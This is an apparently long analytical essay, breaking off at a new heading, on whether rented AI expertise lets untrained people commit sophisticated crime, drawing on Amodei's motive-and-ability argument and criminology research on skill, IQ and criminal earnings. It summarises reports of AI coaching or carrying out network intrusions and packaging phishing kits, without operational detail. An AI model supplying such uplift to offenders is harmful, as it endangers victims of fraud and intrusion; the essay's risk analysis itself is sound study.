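# How rentable intelligence could change who commits sophisticated crime

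## The argument that rented intelligence changes who can offend

Sophisticated crime is crime that an untrained person acting alone could not normally complete, such as breaking into a company's network, extorting money with stolen data or running an investment fraud for months. Most people who would like the proceeds lack the skill. AI companies now rent out expert help for a few dollars, and some people expect this to change who commits such crimes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026) that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

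Amodei starts from the premise that serious harm takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, lone individuals can do only limited damage. He adds that people with more of one may tend to have less of the other. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable temperament, and so has a lot to lose and no reason to do it. He names two exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Such people are rare, but an attack would no longer require one if an AI could walk a "disturbed loner" through a virologist's work, because the loner already has the motive.

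The idea builds on *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy (2000). Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He feared an "empowerment of extreme individuals". The terms "motive" and "ability" are Amodei's. Joy comes closest to this distinction when he remarks in passing that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. In Joy's account knowledge was the last remaining barrier, and Amodei adds that people may soon be able to rent it.

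Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the negative correlation. Amodei answers in a footnote that if an attack takes great ability, everyone who has succeeded at one is able, regardless of how able the people were who wanted to attack but never managed it. The same selection effect applies to hackers and large-scale fraudsters. Even if the ones in prison were all clever, we could infer very little about how many less clever people wanted to commit the same crimes.

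Amodei also has a commercial interest in making this argument. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes the essay as partly a marketing message, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers, though he does not think Amodei is insincere. That is a reason to check each part of the argument separately.

### From mass destruction to crime for profit

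The essay is about mass destruction, especially with biological weapons. Amodei says the concern extends to any field where great destruction is possible but takes skill and discipline, and he gives cyberattacks a single paragraph. He makes no case about fraud or extortion for money. That case needs a separate argument, because a good deal changes between mass destruction and crime for profit.

Motive changes most, because very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers and a great many want money. The negative correlation is also less certain. The virologist would lose everything and gain nothing from a massacre, whereas a good programmer might get rich from extortion. A decent legal salary presumably holds the programmer back, and that depends on the job market. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, suggests that AI may affect cybercrime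 mainly through layoffs that push skilled developers into it. Such layoffs would also change who offends, without making unskilled people more able.

The argument still holds if the correlation between motive and ability is weaker. It requires only that few motivated people have the ability, and a rare skill would be rare among people who want to misuse it even if motive and ability were unrelated.

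Crimes committed for profit also take more steps. A mass killer may not plan to survive, but a thief has to get the money out, keep it and stay out of prison. It is less clear how much an AI system helps with these later steps.

Amodei can work with tiny probabilities, because a motive for mass murder "only has to materialize once". But the claim about profit-driven crime depends on large numbers of people using rented intelligence to commit it, because a handful of extra offenders would not change who offends.

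Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who could use AI to turn disease into a weapon may choose not to. Violent loners are unpredictable, and disease may not appeal to them because it could infect them and is hard to aim. Most may also lack the patience for a process that takes months. Amodei thinks this offers little protection because motives change and committed terrorists are patient. Among millions of people over several years, he expects somebody to try, though probably not as soon as it becomes possible.

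Only half of that reply applies to crime committed for money, because it is no longer enough to show that somebody will try. The objection is also somewhat weaker, since the motive is ordinary and committing fraud carries no risk of infection. Early evidence on take-up is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, but *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* finds that only already-skilled people in the underground use AI coding tools effectively.

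### Capability, uplift and grades of help

*Going equipped* (Ekblom and Tilley, 2000) argues that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. For sophisticated crime, these are knowledge, practical skill, persistence, money and criminal contacts, together called capability. A person who lacks any resource the crime requires will not complete it. For example, a would-be extortionist may know how to lock a company's files but not know anyone who would launder the payment.

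Knowledge is the easiest of these parts for AI to supply. How AI helps with persistence is less obvious, but Amodei's loner lacks discipline as well as skill, and software that keeps working on its own makes up for some of that missing discipline. Contacts look hardest to supply, since a chatbot doesn't provide people who will lend out their bank accounts.

Uplift is the gain in success or speed that a person gets from AI help, compared with doing the same task without it. Organizations use the term quite differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for differences between one version of a model and another.

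The choice of baseline matters too. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, compare a person using AI with a person who has search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, and express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A hacker who breaks into ten networks a month instead of five has a U of 2. For someone who could never have broken into any, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag is crude, since a novice who succeeds once in a thousand attempts also triggers it. But it separates people who become better at a crime from people who become able to commit it at all, a difference that an average over a mixed group of users would obscure.

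Help from AI comes in three grades:

- **Information** is an answer to a question, of the kind a manual or a search engine might also give.
- **Guidance** is a running exchange in which the system takes the user through a task and works out what went wrong. Amodei compares it to technical support for a customer who knows nothing about computers, stretched over weeks or months.
- **Execution** is the work itself. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task of many steps using tools, does the job and the user only has to say what they want.

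*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how AI could go from guiding hackers to doing the hacking itself. In 2025, an AI could already coach a user through setting up cloud servers, scouting a target and starting to use Metasploit, a common toolkit for exploiting known software flaws. According to the paper, AI might soon take over all of the human work, leaving the attacker as a kind of manager who describes targets and objectives.

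Part of the dispute over AI and weapons has been about these grades. Amodei recalls that in 2023 sceptics said Google already had all the information, and later said that models offered theory but not end-to-end help. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The grade affects who can offend because each one requires less of the user than the one before. Information mostly helps people who already know what to do with it. Guidance still requires patience and enough understanding to describe the problem. As long as nothing goes wrong, execution requires little more than the intention to offend and a subscription to a model.

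### Six premises

Extended to crime for profit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Few people with a motive for sophisticated crime are able to commit it.
2. Ability limits which crimes people commit, so those who lack it commit simpler crimes or none.
3. Ability raises what offenders earn and lowers their risk of arrest.
4. AI can supply the ability that motivated people lack.
5. Motivated people will use it.
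6. Police and defenders will not offset the change.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that little besides lack of ability keeps a pool of people from committing sophisticated crime. Low average intelligence among known offenders would be consistent with this, though it has other possible explanations. Premise 3 adds the incentive, on the standard economic assumption that more people offend when offending pays better. But if skilled offenders earn well partly because they are few, many newcomers targeting the same victims could compete away much of the premium, weakening the incentive.

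Premise 4 can be true even if the offender never uses a chatbot. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts "capability packaging", in which criminals use AI-enhanced services that produce phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake emails and websites), adapt published attack code and guide the customer after a break-in. It argues that not every small criminal will become an advanced hacker.

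Many people expect premise 5 to hold. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who work to keep abuse off online platforms. They expected lower barriers to bring in more individual fraudsters, but this is informed opinion rather than a count.

For cyberattacks, Amodei is less sure of premise 6 than of the other premises. He sees at least some hope that cyber defence could keep up with AI attacks, given enough investment.

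The list may be wrong to treat motive as fixed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which Amodei co-wrote, argued that AI could also make people more willing to attack by giving them anonymity and psychological distance from the victim. For example, a thief who has a machine talk to the victim does not have to hear the victim's voice.

### An invented example

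Some arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Every number in it is invented.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 1%, or 100,000 people, have a motive for sophisticated crime. Only 0.2% of them are able to commit it, so there are 200 offenders, each committing one crime a year. AI then raises the share who are able to 5%, or 5,000 people, of whom 4,800 are newly able. A tenth of the newly able offend, so the country now has 680 offenders, and 480 of them, or 71%, are newcomers.

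Alternatively, nobody new joins. The original 200 use AI to work faster, and each commits 3.4 times as much crime as before.

| Invented case | Offenders | Crimes per offender | Total crimes | Newcomers among offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 1 | 200 | – |
| New people enter | 680 | 1 | 680 | 71% |
| Existing offenders do more | 200 | 3.4 | 680 | 0% |

Anyone who sees only the total cannot tell the last two rows apart.

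The 71% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If 1% of the newly able act instead of 10%, there are 48 newcomers, who make up 19% of offenders. Newcomers outnumber the original offenders only if a little over 4% act. If 1,000 of the motivated had already been able before AI, the same technology and the same take-up would add 400 newcomers, who would be 29% of offenders. Newcomers may also commit fewer crimes each. If each of the 200 original offenders committed five crimes a year and each of the 480 newcomers committed one, newcomers would still be 71% of offenders but account for only 32% of the crimes.

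Economists say crime changes on the extensive margin when the number of offenders changes, and on the intensive margin when the amount of crime each offender commits changes. Criminologists have long made the same distinction in other terms. In *Studying Criminal Careers* (1986), a panel of the US National Research Council split the crime rate into participation and frequency, and warned that a change in the total could come from either. The panel cared about the distinction because the remedies differ. Imprisonment works best against a few offenders who each commit many crimes. When many people each commit one or two, imprisoning them is impractical, and it makes more sense to prevent people from starting.

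In early work on AI misuse, Brundage and colleagues reasoned that AI that does a task cheaply lets more people afford an attack, and that AI that anyone can copy or scale up lets existing attackers strike more often. Their example was spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to one victim. With AI, the attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to quantify this for nine types of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers by attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, so losses in their model can also grow without more attackers or attempts. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied across the nine types, but it was never attempts per attacker. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more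 than strong ones. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative, and these results deserve little weight. A language model playing five imaginary experts supplied most of the estimates, and in the one scenario that nine human experts also judged, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk.

Separating the margins is easy when records identify the offender. Andersen, Anker and Andersen (2016), in *A formal decomposition of declining youth crime in Denmark*, used national registers that link each criminal charge to a person. Charges against 15- to 17-year-olds fell from 67 per 1,000 in 2004 to 36 per 1,000 in 2013. The share of teenagers charged at least once in the year fell from 3.8% to 2.1%, while those charged averaged 1.75 charges each in both years. Andersen and colleagues therefore attributed 99.6% of the decline to the extensive margin, the share of teenagers charged. Even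 these registers count only the people whom the police charged. The same calculation is impossible for online frauds and network intrusions when nobody identifies the person responsible.

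## Which crimes abler offenders commit

The first two premises are that few people with a motive for sophisticated crime can commit it, and that those who lack the ability commit simpler crimes or none. Nobody has measured capability across a whole population, but criminologists have studied the link between crime and intelligence, one part of capability, for nearly a century.

### Intelligence and offending

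Offenders score lower on intelligence tests, on average, than other people. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* puts the gap at 8 to 10 IQ points, or about half a standard deviation. It puts the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour at about −0.20, which means differences in IQ account for only about 4% of the variation in offending.

The two groups also overlap a great deal. Suppose offenders have an average IQ of 91 and everyone else averages 100, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15. Then 27% of offenders score above 100, and about 5% score above 115, compared with 16% of everyone else. The gap in average scores therefore doesn't establish premise 1 on its own.

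Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared Finnish men's scores on tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning with nine measures of offending from official records. The men were born in 1987 and took the tests during compulsory military service, and the records cover ages 15 to 21. Offending fell in a nearly straight line as scores rose, except at the ends. The lowest scorers offended slightly less than the group just above them, and the decline flattened or slightly reversed among the highest scorers. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, gives the sample as 21,513 men and quotes the paper's finding that men in the lowest three of nine score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the highest three.

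That difference is large, but it mostly concerns simple crimes. Few people under 21 have been in charge of other people's money or had the chance to run a long investment fraud.

Poverty could produce both low scores and crime. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, tried to rule this out with data from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. They used propensity scores to compare people with different IQs but similar backgrounds. Offending was lower at both ends of the IQ scale than in the middle, which differs from the Finnish line. They also warned that the method might give biased estimates, mainly because of how social class is distributed. If few high scorers grew up poor and few low scorers grew up rich, there are too few comparable people for statistical adjustment to solve the problem.

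Even if higher intelligence does make people commit less crime, that would not show that difficulty keeps people out of sophisticated crime. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams suggests that intelligent people have more self-control, think further ahead and have better legal options. He accepts that they may also be better at evading arrest, but thinks they appear less often in crime statistics mainly because they commit less crime. These explanations would work just as well if every crime were easy. To test premise 2, we need to know which crimes people of different ability commit.

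### Lochner's model of skill and crime

The economist Lance Lochner worked out why ability might reduce some crimes and not others. Lochner (2004), in *Education, Work, and Crime*, models a person who wants the highest possible lifetime income:

1. People start with some skill, some ability to learn and some talent for crime. They divide their time between legal work, learning and crime.
2. Learning costs earnings now and raises skill later. Fast learners gain more from it, so they generally end up with more skill.
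3. Skill raises legal wages. An hour spent on crime is an hour not spent working, so it costs a skilled person more.
4. Crime carries a risk of prison. This also costs a skilled person more, because they lose higher earnings while inside.
5. Skill adds nothing to the proceeds of street crimes such as larceny, but it does add to the proceeds of forgery, fraud and embezzlement.

In a simplified version of the model, one extra unit of skill changes the net gain from an hour of crime by

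χ − w − πβγ

Here χ is what the extra skill adds to criminal earnings and w is what it adds to legal pay. The last term is the added cost of prison, where π is the chance of going there, β discounts future losses, and γ is the extra lifetime income a more skilled person would lose. For larceny χ is zero, so extra skill always deters it. For fraud the result depends on whether χ is larger than the other two terms combined.

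Suppose, for illustration, that extra skill adds $10 an hour to legal pay and $2 an hour to the expected cost of prison. If it adds nothing to the takings from shoplifting, an hour of shoplifting becomes $12 less attractive. If it adds $9 an hour to the takings from fraud, fraud becomes only $3 less attractive, and if it adds $20, fraud becomes $8 more attractive.

Lochner estimated that a typical US property crime carried an expected three days in prison, which cost a minimum-wage worker about $130. Someone earning ten times as much would lose about $1,300 for the same crime.

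The evidence fits the model well for simple crimes. In a 1980 survey of young Americans, 34% of men aged 20 to 23 who had left school after 10 or 11 years reported some income from crime, compared with 24% of those with 12 years of schooling and 17% of those with more. After Lochner adjusted for test scores, family background and local conditions, high-school graduates were still about nine percentage points less likely than dropouts to report criminal income. Men with higher scores on a military aptitude test also reported less criminal income, after accounting for schooling. Because the men reported their own crimes, skill at avoiding the police can't explain these differences. Theft fit the pattern less well, since 16% of men with more than 12 years of schooling reported shoplifting or stealing something worth at least $50, compared with 12% of those who stopped at 12 years.

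The survey had no usable data on white-collar crime, so Lochner turned to arrests for forgery, fraud and embezzlement, comparing men grouped by age and US state. An extra year of average schooling was associated with 11% more white-collar arrests, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3% to +25%, so the true effect could be zero. Earlier work by Lochner and Enrico Moretti had found that an extra year of schooling reduced arrests for violent and property crime by slightly more than 10%. Education therefore seems to deter white-collar crime less than it deters theft and violence, but it may not increase white-collar crime at all. These results are also group averages, and they concern schooling rather than intelligence.

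In Lochner's model, the same skill raises both legal and criminal earnings, so the people best equipped for fraud also have the most to lose. Someone who rents the skill from an AI could get the higher criminal earnings without having a career to lose. But the same AI might also make that person more valuable to an employer, which would restore some of the deterrent.

### Positions of trust

According to Lochner, arrests for theft and violence peak at ages 16 to 18, while arrests for white-collar crimes peak later and decline more slowly. He attributes the difference to skill people build over their careers. But an embezzler also needs a job handling money, and getting one takes time too. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that the stereotypical white-collar offender is a business owner,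 director or manager.

Hacking helps separate the two explanations because it can take skill but doesn't require a promotion. If skill alone made white-collar offenders older, hackers should be older too. Yet Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which hacking suspects followed much the same age curve as other suspects. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2024* (2024) also reports that half of the cybercrime suspects who appear before a judge are under 25. This suggests that access to money and authority explains a good part of the late peak. The comparison is imperfect because teenagers can teach themselves hacking more easily than corporate accounting, and some of the hacking in police files takes little skill.

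### How suspected hackers differ from other suspects

If ability limits which crimes people commit, hackers should score higher on tests of ability than other offenders. *High tech crime, high intellectual crime?* examined this in the Netherlands using scores from a school test that most children take at 11 or 12 and that correlates highly with IQ. It compared 143 cybercrime suspects with 143 suspects of traditional crimes and 143 people with no criminal record, matched by age, sex and country of birth. The cybercrime suspects scored higher than the other suspects but lower than the people with no record.

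RiotIQ, a website about intelligence testing, converted the differences into IQ points in a summary of the study. The cybercrime suspects scored 2.4 to 2.9 points above other suspects and 3.5 to 4.2 points below non-criminals. They also scored about three points below their siblings who had never been suspects, so family background probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But there were only 60 sibling pairs, and most of those differences were not statistically significant.

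The result supports premise 2 only weakly. The suspects are in the predicted order, but the difference is less than three points, which is under a fifth of a standard deviation. The police may mostly catch the less able hackers, or the crimes may have been easy. The most common cybercrimes in the data that Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues used were break-ins to computer systems, and the Dutch records don't distinguish guessing somebody's password from an advanced attack. Another possibility is that hacking depends more on interest and practice than on general intelligence, in which case most people would be unable to hack even if they were bright enough to learn.

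Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues studied how jobs and family life affect cybercrime and traditional crime. They had records for everyone in the Netherlands whom the police suspected of a crime as an adult between 2000 and 2012, except in 2010. The records included 870 cybercrime suspects and 1,144,740 traditional crime suspects. More than half of the cybercrime suspects (470) were also suspected of a traditional crime, which means many were not specialists. The researchers compared different years in the same person's life, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as childhood background.

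| Change in a suspect's life | Odds of cybercrime | Odds of traditional crime |
|---|---|---|
| Living with a partner, compared with living alone | −31% | −21% |
| Living with a partner and child, compared with living alone | −46% | −19% |
| Job outside IT, compared with no job | −10% (not significant) | −7% |
| Job in IT, compared with no job | +14% (not significant) | −11% |
| Studying IT, compared with not studying | +6% (not significant) | −12% |

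The IT results are what one would expect if a technical job deters street crime but provides the knowledge and access for hacking. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues consider them informative even though they are not statistically significant, because the data cover every suspect in the country. But 870 people is a small number for this kind of analysis, and chance could easily produce a difference of 14%. The effect of family life is much better established, and it surprised the researchers, who had expected partners to have little control over what someone does on a computer.

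Other Dutch studies cover persistence, contacts and background:

- **Persistence.** Weulen Kranenbarg, van Gelder and colleagues, in *Is there a cybercriminal personality?*, compared 261 cybercrime suspects with 260 suspects of offline crime and 512 members of the public. The cybercrime suspects stood out for their diligence.
- **Criminal contacts.** Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and Van Gelder, in *Do cyber-birds flock together?*, asked how closely 344 offenders resembled 1,131 of their most important social contacts. Cyber offenders resembled their contacts less in law-breaking than traditional offenders did, so having criminal friends may matter less for becoming a hacker.
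- **Social background.** Van de Weijer and Moneva (2022), in *Familial concentration of crime in a digital era*, found two groups of cyber offenders. In one, relatives had about as much criminal history as the relatives of non-offenders. In the other, they resembled the families of traditional offenders.

All of these studies cover offenders known to the Dutch authorities. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues note that the most skilled hackers may operate from other countries, so the people who commit the most sophisticated attacks could be quite different from the offenders studied.

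### Oleson's study of people with very high IQs

Population studies contain very few exceptionally intelligent people. Roughly one person in 1,700 has an IQ of 148.7 or more, so a group the size of the Finnish one would include about a dozen. In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson describes a survey of 465 people with IQs of at least 130 and an average of 148.7, whom he compared with 756 controls who averaged 115.4. He asked respondents whether they had committed each of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, how often, and whether it had led to arrest or conviction. He also interviewed 44 of the high-IQ group.

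The high-IQ group reported more crime, which Oleson had not expected. Saxton (2018), reviewing the book based on the study, reports that for 50 of the 72 offences, a larger share of the high-IQ group had committed the offence, and that the group had committed more offences per person. The share of people who had committed at least one white-collar offence also rose by about three percentage points from one IQ band to the next. But Oleson's white-collar category ranges from illegally manipulating financial accounts to copying copyrighted material, which a great many people have done.

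Accounts of the study differ on arrests. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) looked at eight offences they classed as violent, including robbery, homicide and carrying a concealed weapon. The high-IQ group had higher arrest rates but lower conviction rates. Marvelli (2017), reviewing the book, writes that high-IQ offenders were arrested, prosecuted, tried and sentenced at lower rates. Both can be true, since people who commit many more crimes may be arrested more often in total but less often per crime. The accounts agree on convictions, and Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* reports significantly fewer convictions per offence in the high-IQ group.

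Oleson's results are hard to generalise because of how he recruited his participants. According to Saxton, he drew them from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons in the United States and Britain, because he wanted to include conformists, estranged outsiders and dropouts. Marvelli gives the society's entry requirement as an IQ of 150. People who join such a society may be unusual in other ways, and a group that includes prisoners will report a lot of crime. Since the controls were distance-learning students and included no prisoners, the high-IQ group's high rate of offending is much less striking, although its low conviction rate is more so.

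The study has other problems. Oleson surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the controls in 2004, and opportunities to hack or copy files changed a lot in between. He had to estimate some IQ scores from information such as education and occupation. People may also invent crimes. Quartz mentions an interviewee who claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. The controls had an average IQ of 115, so the study compares very intelligent people with fairly intelligent ones and doesn't contradict the finding that people with low scores offend more than average. It shows that some extremely intelligent people commit crimes, including serious ones, but not how common this is.

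Oleson's own explanation is that very intelligent people can have weak ties to family, work and society. *High-IQ Crime* quotes a prisoner who had been a management consultant until he lost his job. At 43, with no criminal record and no criminal acquaintances to advise him, he carried out what he called a feasibility study and began robbing banks. The police caught him at the third bank. He had been able throughout his career but turned to crime only after he lost his legal income, as Lochner's model would predict. He chose robbery, which many people commit without such planning.

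### Engineers among violent extremists

The presence of educated people in terrorist groups does not necessarily show that terrorism requires education. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers are strongly overrepresented among the graduates in violent Islamist groups, both in the Muslim world and in the West. A need for bomb-makers seems unlikely to explain this, because engineers are almost absent from violent left-wing groups, which have also used bombs and would presumably have found engineers just as useful.

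At an event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog argued that cognitive factors may explain the pattern better than recruitment for technical skill. On that view, the way some engineers think makes them more receptive to certain ideologies. Profit-driven crime raises a similar question. If programmers are common among hackers, that may be because hacking requires programming or because people who enjoy computers are drawn to both.

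### Which of these AI could supply

AI can most plausibly supply the technical knowledge that an IT worker gets from a job or a degree. It could also replace some of the diligence that seems to distinguish cybercrime suspects. It could have done the bank robber's feasibility study too, though better planning doesn't necessarily lead people to commit more sophisticated crimes.

Rentable intelligence can't make someone a company director or give them authority over a client's account. An outsider with AI help might break into a company's systems and gain some of an employee's access, but that is a different crime with different risks. Embezzlement and insider dealing will probably still be committed by people trusted with money or information.

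AI's effect on legal opportunity is harder to predict, because AI could raise some people's wages and eliminate other people's jobs. AI also cannot provide a law-abiding family or a partner at home, both of which seem to affect who offends. Someone with a good job and a settled life may have little interest in renting criminal skill, even when it is cheap.

If AI brings in new offenders, they are therefore most likely to appear in crimes that people can commit remotely, without a position of trust, and where a lack of technical skill was the main obstacle. Network intrusion fits that description well. Online fraud fits it in part, because it also requires persuasion. The people most likely to take up fraud are those with little legal income to lose. In Lochner's model they have the strongest incentive to offend, but they have so far lacked the skill to earn much from fraud.

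## Whether skill helps offenders earn more and avoid arrest

Premise 3 is that ability raises what offenders earn and lowers their risk of arrest. If it does neither, offenders have little reason to rent it. Researchers have tested the claim about earnings by asking prisoners and street offenders how much they made and, in one case, by looking up mobsters in the census. The claim about arrest is harder to test because it requires data on people the police never caught.

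### Competence among street drug dealers

In the summer of 1992, the sociologists Bill McCarthy and John Hagan surveyed about 475 homeless young people in Toronto and Vancouver. According to a press release from UC Davis, where McCarthy worked, nearly 60% had sold drugs at least once since leaving home and about 10% specialised in it. The dealers made about $101 a day, while other homeless youths made $37 a day from legal work. The most successful dealers badly wanted to succeed, took risks, specialised and were willing to work with others.

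McCarthy and Hagan (2001) also measured competence, which they defined as intellectual capacity, dependability and self-confidence. They used seven questions about attitudes, not an intelligence test. Ouellet and Bouchard (2016) report in *Only a matter of time?* that competence in this study did not predict income directly but increased how much the dealers gained from their contacts and experience. If that holds more widely, intelligence won't add much to the earnings of someone who knows nobody in the trade.

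### Contacts and temperament in Quebec prisons

Morselli and Tremblay (2004), in *Délinquance, performance et capital social*, looked at contacts more closely. They interviewed inmates in five federal prisons in Quebec about each month of the three years before their imprisonment. Their main analysis covers 156 inmates, whose median criminal income was $52,000 a year. It leaves out 49 men who had worked alone, whose median criminal income was below $1,000.

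Each inmate listed up to 15 people who were useful to his crimes, such as partners, suppliers and buyers of stolen goods, and described how close they were to one another. Morselli and Tremblay then discounted contacts who duplicated each other. In its simplest form, their measure is

effective contacts = number of contacts − average number of the other contacts that each one knows

A dealer whose three suppliers all know each other has one effective contact (3 − 2 = 1), since any of them could pass on much the same news and offers. If the three have never met, he has three effective contacts and can act as a go-between.

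After adjusting for age, number of crimes, legal income, time in prison and length of sentence, Morselli and Tremblay found that each additional effective contact was associated with about 30% more criminal income. The association was clearest among men who traded illegally, for example in drugs or high-interest loans. It was smaller among those who committed burglary, robbery or fraud, where it could be due to chance. Morselli and Tremblay acknowledge that higher criminal income may also attract more contacts, because people want to work with someone who makes money.

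The inmates also answered 23 questions about self-control, covering impulsiveness, risk-taking, temper and dislike of complicated mental tasks. A man whose self-control was one standard deviation below average earned about twice as much as a man with average self-control and the same number of crimes and contacts. The effect was strongest among the burglars, robbers and fraudsters. This result is odd because many criminologists treat low self-control as a reason why offenders fail.

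Morselli and Tremblay think crime pays people for taking risks that others refuse. In *Criminal Achievement, Offender Networks and the Benefits of Low Self-Control* (2004), a companion article in English, they add that a high impulsiveness score may partly reflect quick thinking. But impulsive men benefited less from their contacts. The coefficients imply that an extra contact was worth almost nothing to someone one standard deviation more impulsive than average.

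Age, number of crimes and the other background factors accounted for 34% of the variation in income, and adding contacts and temperament raised this to 40%. The analysis did not include intelligence, so it does not show whether intelligence explains any of the remaining 60%.

### Mentors

*Mentors and Criminal Achievement* (Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy, 2006) used the same prison survey. Of 268 inmates, 39% said a mentor had introduced them to a criminal environment, typically in their late teens or early adulthood. The mentors were 11.4 years older on average. Having a mentor raised criminal income indirectly, and it directly reduced crime's harmful consequences for the offender, such as time in prison.

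Ouellet and Bouchard, who also used this survey, found that men with mentors made more money per crime. Men with more partners committed more crimes, but the number of partners made no difference to earnings per crime. This suggests that having an experienced adviser can raise earnings per crime more than having many partners does.

What the mentor contributes is less clear. He might teach technique, introduce a supplier, vouch for the newcomer or talk him out of a foolish crime. *The intangible benefits of criminal mentorship* (Ouellet, Bouchard and Thomas, 2024) points out that earlier research measured results such as income and revealed little about what the person being mentored gets directly. An AI system could replace a teacher much more easily than someone who vouches for people.

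All of these Quebec results come from one survey of men in prison, so they don't confirm each other independently.

### Schooling and income in the mafia

The best evidence that a teachable skill raises earnings in complex crime comes from the Italian-American mafia. *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations* (Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni, 2016) starts from a list of 712 mobsters that the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics drew up in 1960. It traces 414 of them in the 1940 census, which recorded schooling and income. Its main comparison is between 311 of these men and white male neighbours of similar age.

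The mobsters averaged 7.8 years of schooling and the neighbours 8.75. Each extra year was associated with 7.5% to 8.5% more income for mobsters and 9% to 10% more for neighbours, so schooling was worth nearly as much in the mafia as outside it.

The return to schooling differed widely between types of crime. The University of Essex's *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (2016), a press release about the study, gives a return of about 16% per year of schooling for "business criminals", those involved in crimes such as fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion. At that rate, four more years of school would raise income by about 81%, compared with 36% at the 8% rate for mobsters in general. The return was low for mobsters with records of violence, theft or other simpler crimes. Campaniello and colleagues also cite a study of 230 young people who sold drugs for gangs in Rio de Janeiro, in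 which schooling had no clear effect on pay but each year of experience raised it by 5% to 10%.

Campaniello and colleagues suggest that school teaches skills a mobster can use, such as weighing the interest on a loan against the risk that the borrower won't repay, or organising a supply chain. That would explain why schooling paid best in the crimes that involve running something like a business.

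The data have several weaknesses:

- **Hidden income.** The mobsters reported about 20% less income than their neighbours while living in homes worth about 10% more. When Campaniello and colleagues used housing values in place of income, the returns to schooling were similar.
- **Legal income.** Most of the mobsters had at least one business by 1960, and some of these were restaurants, shops or other legal firms. Part of the return may come from ordinary commerce.
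- **Ability.** Brighter children may stay in school longer, in which case some of the return belongs to intelligence and not to anything they learned there.

Schooling does not seem to raise criminals' earnings in general. Ouellet and Bouchard note that neither the Toronto and Vancouver study nor the Quebec one linked conventional education to criminal earnings. Lochner's model would predict this difference between types of crime, since skill should matter more in fraud than in theft.

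### Suicide bombers

Suicide bombing shows what individual ability adds when an organisation chooses the target and supplies the weapon, although it differs greatly from crime for profit. *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) uses biographies from the Israeli Security Agency to study 148 Palestinian bombers from 2000 to 2005.

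The organisations seem to have given more important targets to more able recruits. A 25-year-old was 28 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old to attack a large city, and recruits with some higher education were 13 points less likely to attack a military target, which Benmelech and Berrebi rank as less valuable. In large cities, attacks by more educated bombers also killed more people.

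Forty-two of the 148 failed. Security forces or civilians stopped some, and others panicked, backed out or could not set off the bomb. Those who failed were 18.8 years old on average, about three years younger than the rest. Of those who failed, 7% had any higher education, compared with 23% of those who succeeded.

The result for education rests on very few cases, since 7 per cent of 42 is three people. The result for age is firmer, but age could reflect calmness or maturity as easily as knowledge. Either way, the recruits' own qualities affected the outcome even though other people had done most of the planning.

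### Differential detection

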